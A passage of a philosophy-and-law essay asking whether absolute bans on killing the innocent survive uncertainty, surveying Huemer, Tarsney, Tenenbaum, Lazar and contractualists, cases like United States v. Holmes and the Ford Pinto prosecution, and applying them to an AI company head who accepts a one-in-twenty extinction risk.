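| New South Wales | Yes, if the killer knew death was probable | Yes |
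| Victoria | Yes, if the killer knew death or really serious injury was probable | No, if the threat was of death or really serious injury |
| New Zealand | Sometimes, if the killer knew death was likely | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes, if the killer foresaw a possible death and accepted it | No |

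## Does a moral ban on killing the innocent forbid a small chance of killing them?

Hale's rule that a man ought to die rather than kill an innocent was a moral claim as well as a legal one. In most places the legal bar does not apply to people who only take risks, but the moral claim might. If no benefit could justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see how one could justify a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody.

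Several well-known philosophers have believed in absolute moral prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Kant, who thought we must keep our promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. These rules are clear enough when we know the relevant facts, but less helpful to a man who can't remember whether he made a promise, or to a judge who is only fairly sure that the defendant is guilty.

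A ban on killing the innocent has to deal with probabilities if it is to guide people, because they must decide before they know whether anyone will die. On one reading, the ban forbids only acts that do kill an innocent person, so anyone who takes a risk and kills no one has done nothing wrong. That reading cannot help someone decide beforehand. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The best drug for him is one of those two, but she would be mad to prescribe either.

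### Any risk, certain killing or a threshold

Huemer considers three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to risky acts, and thinks they all fail.

The strictest version of the ban forbids any act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. Nobody could then drive to work, because any driver might hit someone. In a later blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer points out that you might always be carrying a deadly disease without knowing it, so you could not go near anyone. This version forbids the AI company's work, but it also forbids nearly everything else the head of the company could do, including closing the company, since that might kill somebody too.

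The most lenient reading of the ban forbids only acts that are certain to kill. This lets us leave the house despite the small chance that we will kill someone, but it forbids almost nothing, since even a man who points a loaded gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger can't be certain that it will fire.

The remaining possibility is a threshold of risk above which no benefit can justify an act that might kill an innocent person, and below which a large enough benefit can. This is closest to common sense, and the law uses thresholds too, such as the virtual certainty that English juries need before they can infer intention. It is hard to say where the threshold should be and how to deal with several small risks together.

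### A ban on intended killing only

Someone who wants to forbid every risk of breaking the prohibition could instead narrow what it prohibits. Under the doctrine of double effect, intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but causing the same harm as a side effect of pursuing something good can be permissible. A pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing some civilians nearby will probably die, but he may not bomb civilians to frighten their government.

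If the absolute prohibition covers only intended killing, a driver need not worry about breaking it, because she knows she does not intend to kill anyone. Huemer replies that people may have intentions they are unaware of, but he accepts that the doctrine could be limited to conscious ones.

His more serious objection concerns people who intend to kill someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. Suppose a soldier could end a war by shooting a man who is probably an enemy fighter but may be a civilian. The soldier intends to kill him, so the doctrine needs a threshold for how likely it must be that the man is innocent before the prohibition applies. The same three options are available here, with the same drawbacks.

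The doctrine also cannot avoid this problem by forbidding only killings in which the killer specifically wants the victims to be innocent. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender. The pilot could say that he didn't need the victims to be innocent, because his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. A version of the doctrine that accepted this defence would permit the bombing, and so would be worthless.

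None of this does much to rule out what the head of the AI company is doing. Nobody doubts that the eight billion people he endangers include innocent ones, but he does not intend any of them to die. An absolute prohibition on *intended* killing therefore does not apply to him, however high the chance of extinction. Believers in double effect would still ask whether the good he is pursuing is large enough to justify the danger, but that means weighing one against the other, not applying an absolute prohibition. The prohibition would rule out his conduct absolutely only if it also covered unintended killing, and it would then need a plausible rule about risk.

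### Where would a threshold come from?

It seems arbitrary to accept a 27 per cent chance of doing something terrible but not a 28 per cent chance. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts.

The principle is that we should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. But the tails ticket gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, so there is no good reason to choose the heads ticket.

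Tarsney applies this to a man with tickets for a big game who has a vague memory of promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. The man believes that keeping a promise matters infinitely more than enjoying himself. Tarsney represents the choice with these values:

| | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| He paints | +∞ | 5 |
| He goes to the game | −∞ | 20 |

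If the chance that he promised is exactly half, each option has an even chance of being worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only an even chance of that, so painting dominates and he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49 per cent, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent, but it drops to 40 per cent if there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable time.

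This result sets the same 50 per cent threshold for a white lie as for killing someone. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. He regards 50 per cent as a minimum standard that leaves room for stricter rules. He argues elsewhere that the threshold can fall almost to zero when a person is very unsure about the value of all the available options.

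The simple version assumes not only that breaking the promise is infinitely bad but also that keeping it is infinitely good. The second assumption is strange when applied to killing, since a driver does not achieve something infinitely good every time she passes a pedestrian without hitting him. If not killing someone has only ordinary value, the simple argument gives no threshold short of certainty. With or without the second assumption, the argument doesn't forbid a one-in-twenty chance of killing.

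### Small risks add up

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (not J. C. Smith, the law professor), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In Tarsney's retelling of their central case, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. You believe that you ought to kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but that you must never kill one who is oblivious. You can't tell whether either skier is acting on purpose, but for each, the chance that he is innocent is just below your threshold.

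So you ought to shoot each skier, but you must not shoot both, because the chance that *at least one* of them is innocent is above the threshold.

Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and an act has a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. If someone performs five such acts and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), which is below the threshold. A sixth identical act raises the risk to 5.9 per cent, which is above it.

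Huemer thinks that permitting each of the six risky acts but forbidding them together violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. Suppose a bomb disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both would set it off. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the principle does not imply that she may cut both. The six risky acts do not interfere with one another in this way, so it is puzzling that doing all six is forbidden.

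A defender of thresholds could say that there is a limit on the total risk each person may impose, and that the first five acts nearly reach it. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted level, millions of trials will push the total far above that level. We would also have to decide whose risks count. If everybody's do, each conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. Counting only a person's own risks would mean that a juror who has already convicted one doubtful defendant needs stronger evidence than a fellow juror who has not.

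These are good reasons not to give courts a risk budget, but a budget seems much more sensible for extinction. We put up with some wrongful convictions because we need courts, and a country can survive them and try to do better. Nobody thinks extinction would be acceptable for the sake of an AI industry. Extinction therefore seems the strongest case for limiting the total risk across many years and companies. But it is still unclear whose risks should count. If a company must count its rivals' risks, those rivals may have used up the whole budget before it starts.

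### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch give a different answer to the skier case, which Huemer and Tenenbaum both discuss. They argue that we owe the duty not to kill to each person separately. Each skier can object to being shot if he is too likely to be innocent, but no one person bears their combined risk, so no one can object to it. You may therefore shoot both if each skier's chance of innocence is below the threshold.

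The same answer works for the six acts if each of them endangers a different person. There is a 5.9 per cent chance that somebody will die, but nobody bears more than a 1 per cent risk. This answer also explains how it can be permissible to have criminal courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people but unlikely to punish any particular one.

Huemer points out that the answer fails when several acts endanger the same person. If all six acts threaten one man, he bears the whole 5.9 per cent risk, and the original puzzle remains. Huemer concedes that this may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer.

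He was not discussing extinction, but if we apply his point to it, the exception covers every case, because every act that might kill everyone threatens the same people. Suppose a company releases six systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing all of us. Each person on Earth then bears a 5.9 per cent risk, just as the one man did. So although treating the duty as owed to each person separately helps a court make a large total risk acceptable, it doesn't help the company do so.

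In another objection, Huemer supposes that no one may impose more than a 10 per cent risk of death on an innocent person, and that a soldier can end a terrible war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk of being killed.

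Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes an even more extreme case. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which would be small enough to ignore if it were the only risk. But it would obviously be wrong for him to drive. Looking only at the risk to each individual can make an act seem much less wrong than it is.

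### One choice at a time

Tarsney's own solution to the skier case is to judge each choice separately, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. People who believe in absolute prohibitions already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so he thinks they have no reason to assess a series of choices as a single choice.

Jackson and Smith reply with a case in which you are such a good shot that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that you are still making two choices, because you could have shot either skier and spared the other. But if the only possible shot would hit both, you make only one choice, and its risk is over the threshold. On his view, then, you may kill both with one bullet only if you could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks that anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions will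 have to accept something like it.

He explains why with a series of cases, starting with a woman who is allowed to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If she may do this, a thousand people may each do it in different places, although somebody will then almost certainly die. One woman may therefore do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that does the same job. It should make no difference if somebody removes the thousand buttons and leaves only the master button, if the risks are now linked so that exactly ten people will die, or if she finds out their names. But she is then killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which the absolute prohibition forbids.

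Anyone who accepts the first case and rejects the last has to reject one of the steps between them. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the one that removes the thousand buttons and leaves only the master button, because it turns a thousand choices into one.

Applying his solution to extinction would be dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and a company makes a hundred decisions. Each has an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a benefit large enough to justify that risk under the rule. No single decision breaks the rule, but there is a 63 per cent chance that one of them will kill us all. A company could also get round the rule by dividing a large decision into smaller ones.

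### Endangering people as a separate wrong

Tenenbaum thinks the argument went wrong much earlier, because everyone so far has treated a risky act as a lesser form of killing and asked how small the risk must be to make it acceptable. This approach suits people who want as few deaths as possible. But someone who thinks killing is wrong because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimise anything, and has no obvious reason to think that a tenth of the risk is a tenth as disrespectful.

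On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of action, and killing someone, endangering someone's life and imposing a trivial risk are three different kinds. His example is a theory that forbids killing altogether, allows endangering a life only for a very significant good, and allows trivial risks for small goods. These categories depend on more than probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill someone by driving them home than by firing at them from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering them.

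Knowledge also matters more than probability in Tenenbaum's account. If you must not serve meat to vegetarians, you should ask your guest whether she is one, rather than assume she probably isn't because she grew up in Texas. How much evidence you need can depend on what is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines a man who lets children pet his llama for money and knows that it doesn't spit. The man then learns that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but it no longer seems right to say that he *knows* the child is safe. By this standard, the head of an AI company would need extraordinarily good evidence to say that he knew his system was safe. If he thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, he doesn't know that it is safe.

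Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. In one example, a man who takes his dog to work knows that one of his colleagues has a severe allergy, but not which one. The dog would harm that colleague only if the two were stuck in a lift together for a long time, so the man may occasionally take the dog in the lift. He then becomes the lift operator and rides up and down all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is itself an action, and it seriously endangers his colleague. Similarly, it can be sensible to cycle through heavy traffic to one concert but foolish to commute that way for ten years.

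Tenenbaum's approach deals with the company's hundred decisions better than Tarsney's does, because the company has a policy of continuing and that policy endangers everybody. But Tenenbaum does not say how many rides with the dog are too many, and his categories have vague boundaries. The rules in his illustration are also much like English law, in that they allow no exceptions for killing but some weighing of reasons for endangerment. A one-in-twenty chance of extinction endangers people on any reasonable understanding of the word, but under those rules the company could still argue that it was pursuing a very significant good.

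### Ranking values or capping them

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that people who give some moral considerations absolute priority can handle risk if they use neglected tools from decision theory. In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, he works out which versions of an absolute prohibition can handle risk. His main example is a society that could ensure its future happiness by torturing one innocent child. Someone who would never agree to that still has to decide how to treat a *risk* of torturing a child.

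He finds that a fixed threshold fails partly because it ignores the alternatives. If every available act carries a risk above the threshold, the rule forbids them all equally, even if one is far less risky than the others. That would be a serious defect in a race between AI companies if both continuing and stopping were very dangerous.

Two other kinds of rule pass his tests. Under the first, we choose whatever best respects other people, taking the probabilities into account, and consider benefits only to break ties. This rule always recommends something, because one of the options must be the least bad. However, Lee-Stronach notes that the slightest chance of doing what is right then outweighs any amount of good, however certain. If driving to the seaside is very slightly more likely to kill someone than staying at home, the family has to stay.

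The other rule caps the benefits that can be weighed against a wrong. Each additional benefit counts for less, so their total always stays below a limit. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as minus 100, and benefits can never add up to more than 90. Then no amount of benefit can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. A 5 per cent risk of killing one person counts as minus 5, so a moderate benefit can justify it, but no amount of benefit can justify a risk above 90 per cent.

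If each death adds another 100, this rule is extremely strict about extinction risk. The company's gamble kills 400 million people on average, and the benefits still can't count for more than 90. But the rule would also stop a government from opening a motorway on which it expected one driver to kill one pedestrian, if that counts as the government killing the pedestrian. A rule that seems reasonable for one person's choices can leave anyone who makes decisions for millions unable to act.

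Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that good results lose moral value when we get them by doing wrong. This is persuasive about the tortured child, whose suffering produces everyone else's happiness, but less so about risk. If an AI company cures a disease and nobody dies, the cure did not come from killing anyone, so it is hard to see why it should count for less.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies a difficulty for all such models. If some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of doing wrong, it seems a larger amount should be able to outweigh a larger risk. Barrington sets out five conditions that a satisfactory model must meet and criticises the existing models.

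### A strong prohibition that is not absolute

Huemer accepts Barrington's natural thought and stops treating the prohibition as absolute. Killing an innocent person could still be wrong when it would save two lives, or two hundred. The prohibition would have a large but finite weight, which we would multiply by the probability of breaking it. If we must save 1,000 lives to justify killing one person, we must save ten to justify a 1 per cent chance of killing one. There is no fixed probability at which a risk becomes forbidden whatever the benefit, so the puzzle about adding up small risks disappears.

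The figure of 1,000 is invented, and people who hold this view disagree about the right number. But if the prohibition grows in proportion to the number of people killed, then on any figure above twenty, even saving everyone on Earth could not justify a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone on Earth. That looks absurd if the people at risk are the same people who would otherwise die, since most of us would accept a 5 per cent risk of death from an operation that was our only hope of survival. So a strong prohibition must distinguish between endangering people for their own sake and endangering them for the sake of others.

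Ordinary people's judgements seem to fit a strong but limited prohibition better than an absolute one. In four studies, psychologists varied the numbers in moral dilemmas where an action would kill some people and save others. Participants responded to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not to the difference. By that standard, killing one person to save five is about as acceptable as killing ten to save fifty, although the second choice saves 36 more people overall.

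The psychologists then made the deaths uncertain. Participants treated a chance of killing a larger number of people much like the certain killing of a smaller number when the expected ratio was the same, in effect multiplying the number of possible victims by the probability. They did this less consistently when the rescue was uncertain. A separate set of seven studies found that people do not always treat equal increases in risk equally. They judged an action that raised the chance of harm from 25 to 50 per cent differently from one that raised it by the same amount from a higher starting point.

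These experiments suggest that common sense has no firm rule against risking innocent lives. They can't settle what is right, and judgements about a handful of victims may not carry over to eight billion. But if people reasoned about extinction as the participants reasoned about uncertain deaths, they would treat the company's gamble much like killing 400 million people, and ask how many lives it was likely to save.

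### Why a riskier killing is worse

A person can reject every absolute rule about risk and still think the size of a risk affects how badly someone has behaved. In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, workers had checked the building and there was a 1 per cent chance that anyone was there. In another, Allie could hear a voice, and there was an 80 per cent chance that it was a person rather than a television.

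Most philosophers would say that the killing is equally bad in both versions, but that Allie is more to blame in the second. Lazar argues that the second killing is a worse wrong, partly because it is more disrespectful. If Allie goes ahead despite an 80 per cent chance of killing someone, she must think that avoiding the death is worth no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. With a 1 per cent chance, she could think it worth up to 100 times the profit. She may feel sorry for Bruce, but Lazar doesn't think her pity changes what her choice shows about how much she values his life.

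By the same arithmetic, someone who takes a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone values our survival at no more than twenty times what he expects to gain. That would be monstrous if he expected only to make money. The head of the AI company would say that he also expects to cure diseases, or to keep the technology away from someone more careless. His choice might then not show such contempt for our lives, depending on how much of the benefit was real and how much of it was for us.

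Lazar's other argument is that we are secure when we can rely on other people not to harm us, and less secure when our survival depends on luck. By going ahead when she hears the voice, Allie shows that she would have gone ahead at any risk up to 80 per cent. Lazar is mainly interested in risks that end in someone's death, but this reason for complaint does not depend on anyone dying. If the AI company takes its one-in-twenty chance and nothing goes wrong, everyone else can still complain that they survived partly by luck.

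## Does it matter that the risk is spread over everyone?

Dudley and Stephens put the whole danger on one boy. The head of the AI company endangers everybody equally, himself included, which looks much fairer. People have long tried to make killing fairer by spreading the risk, and the oldest way is to draw lots.

### Drawing lots

In 1841 the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg and sank. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, an official summary of the court case that followed, describes a leaking longboat too crowded to row to shore. About a day after the wreck, heavy rain began and the sea grew rough, with icebergs in view. The crew threw sixteen passengers, but no sailors, overboard to lighten the boat. A passing ship rescued the rest the next morning.

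Alexander Holmes was the only one of those sailors who could still be found in Philadelphia, so he alone was tried, for the manslaughter of a passenger named Askin. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Holmes*, a summary for law students, Askin had asked the sailors to wait until they could draw lots, and they refused.

According to the full report of *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Baldwin told the jury that a sailor must put passengers' safety before his own, so sailors not needed to work the boat had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense. He added that people with equal claims should draw lots if they have time, because nothing else protects them from "partiality and oppression", and that the others could use force if the loser resisted. The jury convicted Holmes but asked for mercy, and Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

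Holmes's lawyers thought this unrealistic. They said that nobody casts lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that the crew had followed a kinder rule by sparing the women and keeping married couples together. The prosecution replied that if the sailors' own names had been in the draw, they would have held a lottery only in "dire extremity". A lottery that includes the people who decide to hold it gives them a reason to be honest about whether anyone has to die. That partly answers Lord Coleridge's worry about letting the person who benefits from a death judge whether it is necessary.

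In 1884 Lord Coleridge, giving the High Court's judgment, agreed with the result in the American case but thought it rested on a "somewhat strange ground", that the people in the boat should have chosen the victim "by ballot". This was a little unfair to Baldwin, who had relied mainly on the sailors' duty to their passengers and had wanted a random draw, not a vote. According to the summary of the English case in Open Casebook's *Punishment & Abolition*, Dudley also suggested a draw to Stephens, but the two men later decided it would be better to kill the boy.

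Suppose all four had drawn lots, and eating one of them would have raised the others' chance of survival from 10 per cent to 60 per cent. Before the draw, each man, Parker included, would have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving (a three in four chance of not being chosen, multiplied by 60 per cent), so all four would have had good reason to agree. But three would then have had to kill the fourth, who might well have changed his mind. The lottery would have made the choice of victim fair, but the killing would still have been deliberate, and in England it would still have been murder.

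An extinction risk has no such last step, because nobody has to hold anyone down. The head of the company faces the same chance of dying as everybody else, so the prosecution's argument in *Holmes* suggests that he will be careful. But while the survivors in a lifeboat all gain the same thing, he stands to gain far more than most of the people he endangers, so taking the risk could be rational for him but foolish for them. They also had no say in whether to take it.

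### Deaths that nobody can put a name to

A firm that builds a hundred tower blocks can be almost certain, from past accident figures, that some of its workers will die, and a carmaker that sells ten million cars can be even more certain that people will die in them. We don't call either a murderer, although the test in *Woollin* lets a jury find intention where a defendant knew that death was virtually certain.

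In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons compares a driver who goes through a junction knowing that he will probably hit a particular pedestrian with a developer who begins a large building project confident that some workers will be hurt. The law treats the driver's knowledge as much more culpable, which Simons thinks is hard to explain. Part of his answer is that if it is acceptable to build one tower at a small risk to the workers, building a hundred does not become knowing killing just because the small risks add up to a near certainty that someone will die.

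It can't be enough that the victims are anonymous. A man who leaves a bomb in a crowded station doesn't know whom it will kill, and he is plainly a murderer. The builder differs from the bomber because he has a good reason for each tower, takes precautions on each site, and would be pleased if the expected deaths didn't happen. Without these differences, his position would be much worse. If he leaves out the safety rails to save money, he can't defend himself by pointing to a hundred separately reasonable decisions, because none of them was reasonable.

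Prosecutors in Indiana tried to make a similar case against the Ford Motor Company after three teenage girls burned to death when a van hit their Pinto from behind. *Corporate Homicide* (Swigert and Farrell, 1980) describes how a grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide in September 1978. The grand jury had evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was badly designed but kept making the car. Ford's officials had allegedly estimated how many people would burn and decided that repairs would cost more than paying the victims' families.

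Companies had made that sort of calculation before. Swigert and Farrell quote the sociologist Max Weber on a Chicago tram company in 1904, whose old cars killed or crippled about four hundred people a year. The company paid about $5,000 in compensation for each death and $10,000 for each crippling injury, and had worked out that this was cheaper than taking precautions. The Indiana case was new because a grand jury took such a calculation as evidence of a crime.

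The prosecution alleged only recklessness, not murder, and Ford was acquitted. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), the judge confined the question of recklessness to the 41 days between Ford's recall of the car and the crash, so the jury had to decide whether Ford had been too slow with the recall. Jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not negligent enough to convict under Indiana's homicide law. The acquittal therefore doesn't settle whether it is criminal to sell a car after working out how many people it will kill.

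Swigert and Farrell studied newspaper reports about the Pinto from 1970 to 1978 to understand how Ford came to be charged at all. They concluded that the indictment became possible once the public stopped seeing the Pinto as a faulty product whose harm was spread thinly over many customers and began to see the people it had injured. If they are right, how criminal a risk seems depends a good deal on whether anyone can name a victim. An extinction risk threatens everyone, so nobody can single out a victim beforehand, and nobody would be alive to do so afterwards.

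### One draw or eight billion

In the building and car cases, the risks are largely *independent*, meaning that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely. An extinction risk is *correlated*, because either everyone dies or nobody does. The following comparison is original analysis, and no court has ruled on anything like it.

A manufacturer releases a gas that reaches all eight billion people on Earth. He does it for profit and doesn't want anyone to die. In one version, the gas has an independent 1 per cent chance of killing each person. In the other, it has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a chain reaction in the atmosphere that would kill everyone, and is otherwise harmless.

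Each person's risk is the same in both versions, and so is the average number of deaths, which is 1 per cent of eight billion, or 80 million. But the likely outcomes differ. With independent risks, the number of dead will almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million. The probability that everyone survives is 0.99 to the power of eight billion, a decimal with nearly 35 million noughts after the point before any other digit. With the correlated risk, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies.

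In the independent version, an English jury that followed *Woollin* could find that the manufacturer intended to kill, since he knew that deaths were virtually certain. His lawyer might argue that the charge has to name a victim, and that the named victim had a 99 per cent chance of surviving. I doubt that a court would accept this, because a poisoner could then escape a murder charge by spreading the risk over more people. If the killings were murder, the bar on duress and necessity would apply.

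In the correlated version the jury could not find intention, because a 1 per cent chance is far below a virtual certainty. Nobody would be left to hold a trial if the reaction started. If it did not, nobody would have died, and English prosecutors would have to look for a lesser offence, such as a breach of workplace safety law. The manufacturer could plead duress to that charge.

Intermediate cases make the contrast stranger. In every case in the table, each person's risk of death is 1 per cent and the average toll is 80 million. The cases differ only in how the deaths are linked.

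| How the deaths are linked | Chance that somebody dies | How many die |
|---|---|---|
| All eight billion people share one draw | 1% | Nobody or everybody |
| The world is divided into 200 equal countries, and each has its own draw | 87% | 40 million for each country that loses |
| Each person has a separate draw | Virtually certain | About 80 million |
| A lottery picks one person in every hundred, and the manufacturer kills them | Certain | Exactly 80 million |

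Under the virtual-certainty test, the manufacturer comes closer to murder with each row down the table, though nobody on Earth is in any more danger. The test could therefore give him a legal reason to choose a gas that would kill everyone in any accident.

The rule still has some merit. In the independent version, the manufacturer can't honestly hope that nobody will die. He has accepted 80 million deaths for the sake of profit. In the correlated version, he can hope for a harmless result and even expect one, much as a driver who squeezes past a man on a bridge expects to miss him. If "murder" means killing people intentionally or knowingly, it fits the manufacturer much better in the independent version than in the correlated one.

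But that only affects what we call the crime. It doesn't show that the second manufacturer has treated the people he exposed any better. Each of them faces the same chance of death for the same profit, and the worst outcome for them as a group is a hundred times as bad. The correlated risk is further from murder because of how probability works in large groups, not because of anything about the victims. So the bar's failure to cover extinction risk in England is weak evidence that pressure should excuse someone for imposing such a risk.

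The same comparison applies to the head of the AI company. If his one-in-twenty risk were independent for each person, he would be about to kill 400 million people, more than the population of the United States. People would probably not accept an explanation about his competitors as an excuse.

### Justifying a risk to each person

People usually compare the two gases by adding up the deaths. *Contractualism*, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, rules this out. It holds that an act is right only if we could justify it to every individual, which we test by finding the person with the strongest complaint. On this view, we should save one woman from a fatal illness rather than cure any number of headaches, because no single person with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

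This is clear enough when we know what will happen to whom. Contractualists split into two camps over risk. Rüger (2018) explains the split in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with an example from Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we choose a vaccine.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of death.
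- Vaccine 3 completely cures 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, and we know which children those are.

If we judge the vaccines *ex post*, by what will happen to people, we should choose Vaccine 1, because about a thousand children will die under Vaccine 2 and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. If we judge them *ex ante*, by the chances each child faces beforehand, Vaccine 2 is best. Frick considers one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. We could tell the parents of a child who died under Vaccine 2 that we had done what was best for that child, given what we knew, but we couldn't say that to the parents of the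 thousand children whom Vaccine 3 was never going to help.

Scanlon himself originally took the ex post view and, as Rüger notes, later changed his mind and credited Frick's argument.

For Frick, the two gases are equally bad, since each person has the same complaint about the same 1 per cent risk. The ex post view treats them differently. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes that view as concerned with the chance that *someone* will suffer a harm, whoever it turns out to be. With the independent gas, somebody is certain to die and so to have the strongest possible complaint. With the correlated gas, there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will have such a complaint. Ex post contractualists would therefore tend to rank the gases in the same order as *Woollin* does, and for a similar reason, since both rankings depend on how likely it is that there will be any victim.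 I think this counts against the ex post view when it is applied to extinction, because the view gives no extra weight to the number of people who would be victims together.

Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns ignorance. Suppose a villain has shut each of 26 hostages in a glass box, and 25 of the boxes have extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside but not killing them. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist will say you should save her, because her complaint is much stronger than any other hostage's.

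Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, then the expected value for each hostage is about 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 boxes and about 9.62 if he shoots at the last box. Each hostage therefore has better prospects if he shoots at the last box. So Frick's view lets the villain kill one person to spare 25 others a much smaller injury, only because nobody knows who is in which box, and this is what contractualism was meant to prevent.

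Rüger's objection seems to me a serious problem for Frick, but it is much weaker against his treatment of a correlated risk. In the opaque boxes case, somebody is already in the last box, and if we knew who, we would see that person's interests being sacrificed to other people's. In the correlated version of the gas case, no amount of information would reveal such a person, because the chain reaction would kill everyone if it started, and otherwise nobody would lose their life for anybody else's benefit. The objection does apply to the independent version if, say, a gene determines who is vulnerable, because 80 million people would then already be in the same position as the person in the last box.

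So an extinction risk might be the case where it makes most sense to judge by each person's chances. Judging that way would help the company only if the gamble were good for each person. Frick could defend Vaccine 2 to Ann because it was better for her than the alternative. Suppose that death is worth 0 and the best possible life is worth 10. Someone whose life is now worth 8 gains from a 5 per cent risk of death only if success would raise her life above about 8.4. Someone whose life is already worth 9.6 can't gain from that risk, because a 95 per cent chance of the best possible life is worth only 9.5. The company would have to justify the risk to that person in some other way, and contractualists reject justifications like "it was good for most people".

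### When people's interests conflict

When no option is best for everyone, Frick compares the strongest complaints on each side. His example is a trapped miner, Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for a hundred other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because the safety work would reduce each of the other miners' risk by only two percentage points.

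Rüger doubts that the ex post view has to disagree, since the chance that at least two of the hundred will die for lack of the safety work is only about 60 per cent. Larger numbers raise a more serious difficulty. With a thousand other miners, rescuing Jones would leave an average of twenty to die, and Frick accepts that at some number we ought to let Jones die. His theory can't explain why, so he would add a principle that takes account of how much life will be lost overall. Rüger objects that it is then unclear what purpose contractualism still serves.

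Extending Frick's reasoning to AI gives an absurd result. A patient who will certainly die without a new drug has more at stake than anyone who faces a 5 per cent chance of death. If only the strongest complaint counts, we should run a 5 per cent risk of killing eight billion people to save her. Many contractualists would answer that a complaint about being endangered counts for more than a complaint about not being rescued. They may be right, but it would have to count for at least twenty times as much to change the answer. It is simpler to accept, as Frick does, that the number of people affected sometimes matters.

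Fried (2012) argues more broadly, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, that many of the principles contractualists propose are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary activities that carry some risk. A motorway or a hospital will eventually kill somebody, and that person's complaint will always be stronger than a commuter's complaint about a longer journey.

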